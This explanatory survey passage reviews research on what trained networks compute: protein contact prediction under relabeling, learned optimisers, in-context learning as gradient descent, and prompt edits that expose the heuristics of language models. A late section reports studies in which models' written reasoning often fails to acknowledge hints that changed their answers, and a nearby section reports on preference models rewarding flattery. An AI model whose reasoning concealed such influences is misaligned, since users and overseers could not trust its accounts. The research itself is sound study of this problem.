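Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the coevolution claim with a change that should have no effect if the claim is true. They renamed the amino acids consistently throughout a family. For example, every L might become W and every W might become K. The frequencies stay the same, so if 40% of the rows had L in column 10 and W in column 50, 40% now have W and K in those columns.

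A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment must predict the same contacts as one fitted to the original. Renaming rearranges the couplings for each pair of positions without changing their values, so the Frobenius norm stays the same. Batra and Keluskar prove this for both the inverse-matrix and pseudolikelihood methods, provided the fit penalises large couplings equally for all letters and the renaming leaves the gap symbol unchanged. The inverse-matrix method predicted identical contacts in all 136 runs.

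For the language models, they measured overlap, the share of a model's L/2 top contacts that it still predicted after the renaming. They compared three kinds of renaming. Random renaming could send any letter to any other. Similar swaps kept each letter within its own group, using six groups of chemically similar amino acids, such as I, V, L and M. Dissimilar swaps always moved a letter to a different group. The table gives average overlaps. "All" means as many letters as possible, which is 20 for random renaming, 15 for similar swaps and 14 to 16 for dissimilar ones.

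| Model | Renaming | 2 letters | 6 letters | 10 letters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 650M | random | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| ESM-2 650M | similar | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.655 |
| ESM-2 650M | dissimilar | 0.570 | 0.247 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| MSA Transformer | random | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| MSA Transformer | similar | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | random | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
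| AMPLIFY | similar | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Potts (inverse matrix) | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ESM-2 figures cover nine proteins, and the other two language models were tested on four and three. Larger versions of ESM-2 did better with similar swaps but not with random renaming, where the overlap was 0.042 for the smallest model and 0.035 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The contact head gave much the same result as the categorical Jacobian, so the method of extracting contacts does not explain the failure.

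Some of the lost contacts were correct. For ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, 73.7% of ESM-2's predicted contacts were real before random renaming and 5.3% after it. For the inverse matrix, the figure was 31.6% both times.

Similar swaps rename fewer letters than random renaming, so they might do less harm simply because they change less of the sequence. Batra and Keluskar tested this on cytochrome c, where similar swaps changed 76 of the 104 positions and ESM-2 kept 0.699 of its contacts. When they put random letters at the same 76 positions instead, ESM-2 kept 0.013, so the number of changes cannot explain the difference. However, the control does not show whether consistent renaming matters, because the random letters were both inconsistent and chemically dissimilar. Choosing a similar letter independently at each position would separate these two effects.

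Swapping all 15 letters for chemically similar ones left an overlap of 0.675 in ubiquitin but only 0.071 in part of protein G, which comes from a bacterium.

A renamed protein is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model might fail just because the input is strange. Batra and Keluskar measured strangeness by how much the renaming lowered the probability that ESM-2 gave to the sequence's letters. Stranger sequences tended to lose more contacts, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But under random renaming, strangeness stopped rising after six letters, while the overlap kept falling from 0.354 to 0.015. Under similar swaps, strangeness kept rising while the overlap stayed above 0.65. Strangeness alone explained 49% of the variation, and adding the kind of renaming raised this to 62%.

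This reply is only partly convincing, because once the model assigns the letters about the lowest probability it can, the measure may stop rising even if the sequence is becoming less recognisable in other ways. A better reply is that the claim under test also applies to strange inputs. A method that used only column statistics would give the same contacts whatever the letters were called, so a single failure refutes the claim, whether or not strangeness caused it.

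### What the test leaves standing

The test refutes the claim that these language models compute contacts from column statistics alone. This claim was never very plausible for ESM-2, because a single sequence has no column statistics. The result is more informative for MSA Transformer, which reads a whole alignment. It had all the information that the Potts model used and still lost most of its contacts.

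A separate claim is that the weights store statistics of families seen in training. For example, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the work of Zhang and colleagues to show that protein language models memorise and retrieve coevolution patterns. The renaming test does not refute this claim. A network that stored a separate Potts model for each of thousands of families would have to recognise a protein's family from its letters before it could use the right couplings. Random renaming would make the family unrecognisable, so the predicted contacts would change. Swaps between similar amino acids would do less harm, because natural relatives often differ by such swaps. Batra and Keluskar found this pattern in most of their tests.

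They also refitted the Potts model after each renaming but did not retrain the language models, and they acknowledge that a retrained model might pass. It almost certainly would, because a network like ESM-2 starts with no information about what each letter stands for, so renaming all its training data consistently would give it the same problem with different symbols.

The evidence that ESM-2 stores family statistics is fairly good. The model's accuracy depends on how many relatives of a protein it saw in training, it does much worse on unfamiliar proteins, and its couplings partly match those from alignments. Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate that storing couplings for every pair of positions in 20,000 families would take 261 billion parameters, but storing only those for likely contacts would take about 4 billion, close to the size beyond which ESM-2 improves little. This estimate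 is weak support, since nobody knows how efficiently a network stores couplings.

It is less clear whether the stored statistics belong to whole families or to shorter segments that many families share. It is also unclear how much of the contact prediction depends on coevolution within a family. Researchers could test this by taking some of the families in a training set, shuffling each column of their alignments separately, and training a model on the result. Shuffling would preserve the letter frequencies at each position but remove the correlations between positions. If the model still predicted those families' contacts, it must have learned them from something other than coevolution within the family.

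## Known optimisation methods inside trained networks

Gradient descent is normally used to train networks, but researchers have argued that some trained networks have themselves learned to use it or a closely related method. They studied two kinds of network whose task is itself a form of learning: learned optimisers, which adjust the weights of another model, and transformers that infer a rule from examples in a prompt.

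### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is a procedure that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Plain gradient descent changes a weight by −α × g, where g is the gradient of the error with respect to that weight and α is the learning rate. Momentum, a popular refinement, keeps a running total v of past gradients:

new v = βv + g

change in weight = −α × new v

If β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a gradient of 1 followed by gradients of 0 changes the weight by −0.1, then −0.09, then −0.081, and a larger β would make the effect last longer.

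Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, replaced these formulas with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state h from one step to the next. At each step the network receives only the gradient for one weight:

new h = F(h, g)

change in weight = r · (new h)

Training determines the function F and the readout weights r. The target model's weights all share F and r, but each has its own state.

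The researchers trained optimisers for four tasks: fitting random linear regressions, minimising the Rosenbrock function (a standard test with a curved valley), training a network of 8,577 parameters to separate two crescents of points, and training a convolutional network of 82,250 parameters to read handwritten digits. They compared the learned optimisers with three standard ones, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, which they tuned on each task. The learned optimisers had the lowest error, averaged over a run, on all four tasks.

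### Varying the gradient

To see what an optimiser does at one moment, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held its state fixed, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting change in the weight. Standard methods produce recognisable curves:

| Method | Change in weight plotted against gradient |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | a fixed straight line |
| Gradient clipping | a line that goes flat at large gradients |
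| Momentum | a line that shifts up or down with past gradients |
| RMSProp | a line that gets shallower after large gradients |

For example, if gradients of 1, 2, 10 and 20 change a weight by −0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.5, the optimiser is clipping. The steepness of the curve of weight change against gradient, measured at a gradient of zero, gives the effective learning rate, which is 0.1 in this example.

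The learned optimisers' curves flattened too, but this alone is weak evidence of clipping. The recurrent networks' state values stay within fixed limits, so the effect of a gradient must level off once the gradient is large enough. The point where the flattening begins matters more. In linear regression, almost all the gradients fell on the straight part of the curve, so the optimiser hardly clipped at all. On the Rosenbrock function, a small but significant share reached the flat part. The curve of the optimiser for handwritten digits turned back, so very large gradients produced smaller changes than moderate ones. This happened in several training runs, and the researchers could not explain its purpose.

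### Linearising around a fixed point

Momentum depends on past gradients, which the network can remember only through its state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore perturbed the state as well as the gradient. They began by searching for a fixed point, a state h* that stays the same when the gradient is zero, so that F(h*, 0) = h*. Close to this point, a linear formula approximates the network:

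new h − h* ≈ J(h − h*) + b g

J is the Jacobian of the new state with respect to the old one, and b is the sensitivity of the new state to the gradient.

The eigenvectors of J split this formula into separate equations. If v is the amount of one eigenvector in h − h*, and β is its eigenvalue, then

new v = βv + a g,

where a is a constant. This is the momentum formula, apart from the scaling of the gradient. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, a disturbance loses 10% of its size at each step and takes about seven steps to halve. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, it halves in one. A network with many state values therefore behaves, near a fixed point, like many momentum optimisers running at once, each with its own timescale and learning rate.

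This is true of almost any smooth recurrent network near a fixed point, whatever it has learned. The evidence for momentum comes from the trained optimisers themselves. On the three tasks other than handwritten digits, their states converged to a single fixed point, and only one or two eigenvectors had much influence on the weights. Moving the state along the main eigenvector shifted the curve up or down, as momentum does.

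The closest match to a known method was an optimiser for linear regression that performed as well as tuned momentum. Its main eigenvalue and the corresponding learning rate equalled the best settings for momentum, which the researchers could also derive mathematically. When they ran only the update equation with these two values, it behaved almost exactly like the full network. This is strong evidence that the optimiser had learned momentum and little else. But with further training it began to outperform momentum, so it must have learned something more.

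### Schedules and a new form of adaptation

Two of the optimisers had learned a learning rate schedule. Even with a gradient of zero, their states drifted from the starting point to a fixed point. The drift didn't change the target model's weights, but it raised the effective learning rate and then lowered it. Engineers often program a similar warm-up and decay by hand.

The trained optimisers adapted their learning rates through a new mechanism. The researchers held the gradient at various non-zero values and found the fixed point for each. On the three tasks other than handwritten digits, these points formed an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulled the optimiser's state towards one end of the curve, where the effective learning rate was lower. RMSProp has much the same effect, but it divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The optimiser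 for handwritten digits had a line of fixed points even when the gradient was zero, with a different learning rate at each.

An investigator who could only feed gradients to the network might still detect most of this behaviour. One gradient followed by zeros would reveal momentum, and a run of large gradients followed by small ones would reveal the lower learning rate. But these tests would not distinguish the S-shaped curve from RMSProp's running average, because the difference is in the network's internal steps.

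The optimiser for handwritten digits also used different learning rates for different layers, and lower rates for biases than for weights. It received no information about layers, so it may have distinguished them by the size of their gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation and that they cannot fully explain how the mechanisms work together.

### One gradient step in a prompt

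A transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt while its own weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. Suppose the prompt contains two examples of an unknown rule, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for y when x is 3. This last x is the query. A line through the origin with slope w has the error

L(w) = [ (w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)² ] / 4.

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 raises w to 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. Raising the query by a small amount raises the prediction by the same amount, so the sensitivity to the query is 1. Least squares, which finds the line with the smallest error, gives a slope of 2, a prediction of 6 and a sensitivity of 2. For both methods, the sensitivity equals the fitted slope.

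A single attention layer can compute the gradient step if it leaves out the softmax that normally makes attention weights sum to 1. Such a layer is called linear attention. It can multiply each example's y by the product of that example's x and the query, and add up the results:

(0.2/2) × [ 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) ] = 3.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a formula for weights that make a layer do this for any number of inputs. They then tested whether training would lead to the same solution. Each prompt had ten examples, with ten inputs and one output apiece, generated from a new random linear rule.

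They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent over 10,000 new tasks, measuring the difference in predictions, the difference in sensitivities to the query, and the cosine similarity between the sensitivities. The cosine compares directions and ignores size. Any two positive slopes on a single input have a cosine of 1, so the cosine can distinguish methods only when there are more inputs. For example, suppose the true rule is y = x1 + x2 and the examples are (2, 0) with y = 2 and (0, 1) with y = 1. One gradient step from zero gives slopes in the ratio 4 to 1, while least squares gives equal slopes, so the cosine between the two slope vectors is 0.86.

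The trained layer agreed almost perfectly with gradient descent on all three measures. von Oswald and colleagues point out that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they made three further checks:

- After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched those from the formula. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same error.
- On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.
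- When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row, with each update shrunk by a quarter, its error fell exactly as that of repeated gradient steps did.

The comparison of weights is especially strong evidence because it tests the procedure as well as the answers. But a single linear attention layer can compute little else that would help. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that, for normally distributed inputs, such a layer minimises its average error by taking one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step size can differ between directions. If all the inputs vary equally and independently, the best step size is the same in every direction. It is 0.48 for ten examples that each have ten inputs of variance 1, and would be 1 with unlimited examples, so the best layer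 takes smaller steps when it has less data.

### Deeper networks and second-order methods

Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step so that they vary more evenly across directions. For a five-layer network, the match required tuning two numbers per layer, and averaging the weights worked only with a better correction. Ahn and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this kind corresponds to a point where the gradient of the training error is zero, but not that training always ends there. The match was also weaker in networks with softmax attention or layer normalisation, which ordinary transformers have.

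Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers use a different kind of algorithm. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the gradient of the error. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which lets them take much better steps. One of them, Iterative Newton, repeatedly improves an estimate M of 1/S, where S is the sum of the squared inputs:

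new M = 2M − M × S × M.

In the example with one input, S is 1² + 2² = 5, and the slope is M × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10M. Starting from M = 0.1 gives the same first slope as gradient descent:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent needs eight steps to reach 1.992, and every further Newton step doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

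Fu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained on regressions with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They trained a new readout to get a prediction from each layer, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave the most similar predictions. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton steps. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

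Fu and colleagues repeated the test with inputs that varied 100 times more in half of the directions than in the other half. This slows gradient descent, which needed about 2,000 steps, but has little effect on second-order methods. The transformer still matched 21 Newton steps. These results make it very unlikely that each layer performs one plain gradient step. They do not show that the transformer uses Iterative Newton specifically, because BFGS, another second-order method, fitted similarly well. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. A readout trained afterwards can also extract information that later layers do not use.

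The two sets of findings are compatible, because a single linear attention layer cannot carry out the longer calculation. The explanations are also less distinct than their names suggest. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges as fast as a second-order method.

### From regression to classification

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the comparison to classification, which is closer to what language models do when they choose the next word. Each prompt contained labelled points on a sphere, and the network had to label a new one. The main experiment used 100 examples and five classes. They found that a trained linear attention layer closely matched one gradient step on the same three measures that von Oswald and colleagues used.

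A softmax attention layer mostly matched a step of kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence shrinks with its distance from the query. The learning rate depended on the prompt and was smaller when many examples lay close to the query. The layer did better than linear attention, which could let many moderately close points outweigh a few very close ones.

However, the same formula also describes a weighted vote, in which each example votes for its own class and closer examples count for more. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single gradient step from zero is equivalent to it. Both descriptions give the same output for every prompt, so perturbing the prompt cannot distinguish them. Some of the trained softmax layers instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The study covers only networks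 with one layer.

Other theoretical work has extended the gradient-descent account to transformers whose inputs are whole functions, such as the temperature across a surface. In *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent*, Mishra, Patel and Tewari (2025) proved that suitable weights make such a transformer perform gradient descent, and found in experiments that training recovered those weights.

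### Pretrained language models

These transformers were all trained on prompts made of examples and a query. A language model trains mostly on ordinary text, so it may learn from examples in some other way. In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that in-context learning in language models resembles fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the model's own weights. This is much stronger than the claim that a transformer fits a small linear model inside its layers.

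*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence. One of the original measures compared the change that examples in the prompt made to each attention layer's output with the change that fine-tuning made. It rescaled the outputs before subtracting the starting output from each, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity over five datasets was 0.09, the same as for untrained networks. On a corrected measure of changes in attention, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained networks 0.15, though the untrained networks scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets. Untrained networks cannot learn from examples, so most of the apparent similarity did not come from in-context learning.

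Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to expect a difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning changes a layer using gradients from later layers. A version of gradient descent without this backward flow raised the first similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on average over six datasets, which is still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the effect of example order in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Swapping the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) has no effect on a gradient step that uses both at once. But when the researchers gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight examples in a prompt, in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with versions of gradient descent that do depend on order. The model's most probable words also differed substantially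 between prompting and fine-tuning.

These results are good evidence against an exact equivalence with fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning just one set of weights in a single layer, but could not test every part of the network. A language model might also perform an approximate gradient step whose result depends on the order of the examples.

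*From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and other pretrained models on regression examples in a prompt, and described the role of gradient descent as still under debate. Changing the examples could rule out some methods, even for models with private weights. In the example with one input, changing the second example's y from 4 to 5 raises the prediction for a query of 3 by 0.6 under one gradient step and by 1.2 under least squares. If the first example is (2, 4) instead of (1, 2), the effect is still 0.6 under one gradient step but falls to 0.75 under least squares. Such a test could rule out a single gradient step, but it could not distinguish many gradient steps from other methods that reach the least-squares answer.

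## Edited prompts and the heuristics of language models

Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so a small change to a prompt means altering one number, name, clause or formatting feature and keeping the rest the same. These edits leave a prompt that a person might have written, whereas deleting a word can break the grammar.

The investigator also has to know how the edit affects the correct answer. Suppose a problem says that Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and asks how many pencils she has. Changing "Ana" to "Omar" or adding that five of the pencils are blue leaves the correct answer at 36, while changing 3 to 4 raises it to 48.

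A model that gets the original right and an edited version wrong is brittle, meaning that whatever rule it follows fails on some prompts. Identifying the rule requires looking at the wrong answer itself. An answer of 31 to the version with blue pencils suggests that the model subtracts any leftover number, because few other rules would give exactly 31. An answer of 40 would show only that the model made a mistake.

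### Why one run is not enough

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. If a model solves a problem half the time, and an investigator runs it once before and once after editing the prompt, the answer will change from right to wrong in a quarter of such comparisons even if the edit has no effect.

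With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate. For p = 0.5, this is 16 percentage points with 20 runs, and it takes 200 runs of each version to reduce it to 5.

At temperature zero, a language model always chooses the most probable token, but its answers can still vary between runs. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran each of 240 prompts five times on each of 38 models at temperature zero. The final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times on average over the five runs. One likely cause is rounding errors that depend on how a server groups requests.

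Running many different problems once each also averages out the randomness, but the result then describes the average problem and not any particular one.

### Changing names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether models had learned to solve school maths problems or only to repeat familiar solutions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,500, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems.

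Of 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than on a typical edited set. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models imitate solutions they have seen instead of reasoning.

They also thought it striking that accuracy varied between sets by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another, but chance could produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18.

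Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models with a better statistical test. For each model they fitted the formula

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of editing.

The baseline allows for some templates being harder than others. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling whole templates, since 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The effect of editing was statistically significant for only eight models. The others may still have had small drops, which are hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

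The edited problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, so the edits had made the arithmetic harder as well as unfamiliar. Adding the size of the numbers to the formula made the effect of editing non-significant for four of the eight models.

Changing the format of the worked examples in the prompt gave clues to why models did worse on the edited problems. The small model phi-2 no longer did worse when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. Two other models did worse only with the original format, and the drop did not depend on the size of the numbers. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from the training data.

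### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell for every model, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two quite different models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

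The wrong answer suggests a heuristic of using every number in a problem in some operation, which would work on most school problems because they rarely contain irrelevant numbers.

The clause also makes the problem longer, and the added length alone might cause errors. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these explanations by adding different kinds of text to the same problems. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B when it wrote out its reasoning.

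| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Neutral text without a number | 94.1% |
| Neutral text with a number | 89.8% |
| Misleading clause with the same number | 78.0% |

Extra length lowered the score by about 1 point, including a number lowered it by another 4, and the clause's misleading meaning lowered it by a further 12. The model is therefore much more likely to use a number when the clause seems to call for a calculation.

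Qu and Gomes then took problems that the model solved with the neutral text but not with the misleading clause, and replaced its internal activity on the misleading version with its activity on the neutral one. Doing this at any of the first 22 of the 80 layers fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 it had almost no effect, so the error had already arisen. Other experiments suggested that the layers between 22 and 36 determine which operations the model uses.

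They also doubled the output of 134 attention heads that seemed to counteract the misleading clause. This corrected 51% of the wrong answers, but doing the same to randomly chosen heads corrected 19%, so some of the errors were easy to reverse.

### Later models

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, edited the same 100 problems in several ways. The table gives accuracy, weighted so that larger edits count more.

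| Model | Unedited | Paraphrased | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| phi4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences had little effect on three of the four models. The last column is harder to interpret, because a model that uses the wrong operation when told to may be following the instruction rather than failing at maths. All four models did badly when an edit made the problem impossible. The three larger ones pointed this out in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise usually calculated an answer.

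Models can still do worse on harder problems when the prompt includes irrelevant text. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to 60 graduate economics problems, and accuracy across the 38 models fell from 58.7% to 46.4%, with all but one model doing worse. Accuracy fell 11.4 points for models that reason at length by default and 13.9 points for models without a reasoning mode, a difference that could be due to chance. The unedited problems had no neutral text added to match the length, so the extra length could explain part of the drop.

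Results also depend on the kind of edit. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Two small models, phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, made no errors even with 128 added rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. The averages show that Claude was brittle under these edits, but not which of its rules failed.

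### Edits that change the method

An edit can also make the usual method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult maths problems. The original method still works on one version, while the other requires a different method.

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
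| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The new problems were harder than the originals, so the fall in the last column does not prove that the models were repeating memorised methods. The individual wrong answers are more informative. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat must therefore speak second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

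Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12, the answer to the original problem. It was right in 10 of 20 runs, and the researchers traced three of the 10 mistakes to treating the new condition as the old one. A single run could have suggested that the model always made this mistake or that it never did. The researchers also inspected 20 errors from each model by hand and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's.

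Making the same edit in two parts of a prompt and comparing the effects can test which text a model relies on. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) put typing errors either in the relevant part of a maths problem or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the errors were in the relevant part. It fell by only 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant passage, a drop that could be chance. General damage to the text therefore cannot explain the larger fall.

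### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to the question. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
3. Count the questions on which the model switches to that answer.
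4. Find the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 60 of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 15 of those 60, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The hint has to be wrong, because a model might reach a correct hinted answer without using the hint. If the questions are open-ended, the model is also unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

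*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But the measured rate depends heavily on the kind of hint and on who judges the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the verdicts of a Claude Sonnet model with those of a separate classification pipeline:

| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, judged by Sonnet | Acknowledged, judged by pipeline |
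|---|---|---|
| Pressure to be consistent | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Pressure to agree (sycophancy) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer from a grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Improperly obtained answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sycophancy hints had the second-lowest rate according to Sonnet and the highest according to the pipeline, so even the ranking is uncertain.

A model might also mention a hint in some runs and omit it in others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) generated 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, the figure for one small model reached almost 90% with 16 responses. For two other kinds of hint, extra responses made little difference. The paper concludes that when a response doesn't mention the professor, its reasoning text is often incomplete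 rather than false. However, if each response independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 responses. A user who reads one response would still usually see no mention of the hint.

### Paired answers and preference models

Developers often train language models with a preference model, a network that scores answers according to how much people are likely to prefer them. The difference between two scores r1 and r2 gives the probability that a person would choose the first answer:

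1 / (1 + exp(r2 − r1)).

Scores of 2.0 and 1.5, for example, give 62%.

People may choose longer answers because these tend to contain more information. A preference model trained on these choices could learn to reward length itself, just as a cow classifier can learn to detect grass. To test for a heuristic like this, an investigator writes two answers that have the same content but differ in one feature. Adding "What a thoughtful question" tests flattery, and turning a paragraph into a bulleted list tests structure. Length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add content.

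A higher score for the edited answer shows that the preference model relies on the feature, but this reliance may not be a mistake, since a list may be easier to read. To check, the investigator needs people's judgements of the same pairs. If the model chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs and people did so in 40, it would be overvaluing length by 30 percentage points on those pairs. A preference model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so this test needs many pairs instead of repeated runs.

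### Simple rules in individual neurons

All these experiments observe a model from outside. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models to see how they complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main model, Llama3-8B, represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

Replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers raise the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of this increase.

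Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Several such rules together can pick out an answer that none could alone. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Then 158, the right answer, gets three points and every other number gets at most two.

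The researchers defined several types of pattern and classified a neuron as following one if its strongest responses overlapped sufficiently with the pattern. By this test, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one pattern. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The other neurons evidently still favoured the right answer in many cases.

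Editing the numbers in the prompts could have established much of the model's input-output rule. An investigator could test all 501,501 additions in which both numbers and the answer lie between 0 and 1,000. But a perfect set of answers would fit written addition, a memorised table and a collection of pattern rules equally well. Errors would help distinguish these procedures only if the procedures predicted different errors. An answer of 168 to 226 − 68, for instance, could come from forgetting to borrow, but it also satisfies two of the three rules above. Finding the neurons and switching them off distinguished the explanations.

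Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the pattern types themselves, so the model's own categories might be different. Models that represent each digit as a separate token might also use a different method, since written arithmetic works digit by digit.

### The bag of heuristics hypothesis

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Some researchers have proposed the much broader hypothesis that everything a neural network does comes from many simple rules learned from the training data, with some rules taking the outputs of others as inputs.

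The main objection to the heuristics hypothesis is that it describes any computation. A logic gate follows a very simple rule, and enough connected gates can carry out any algorithm, including written addition and search. If "heuristic" can mean any simple step, no experiment could refute the hypothesis. Defenders reply that it predicts that people can understand the network once they have divided it into heuristics. But someone can understand every gate in a computer and still not know what its program does.

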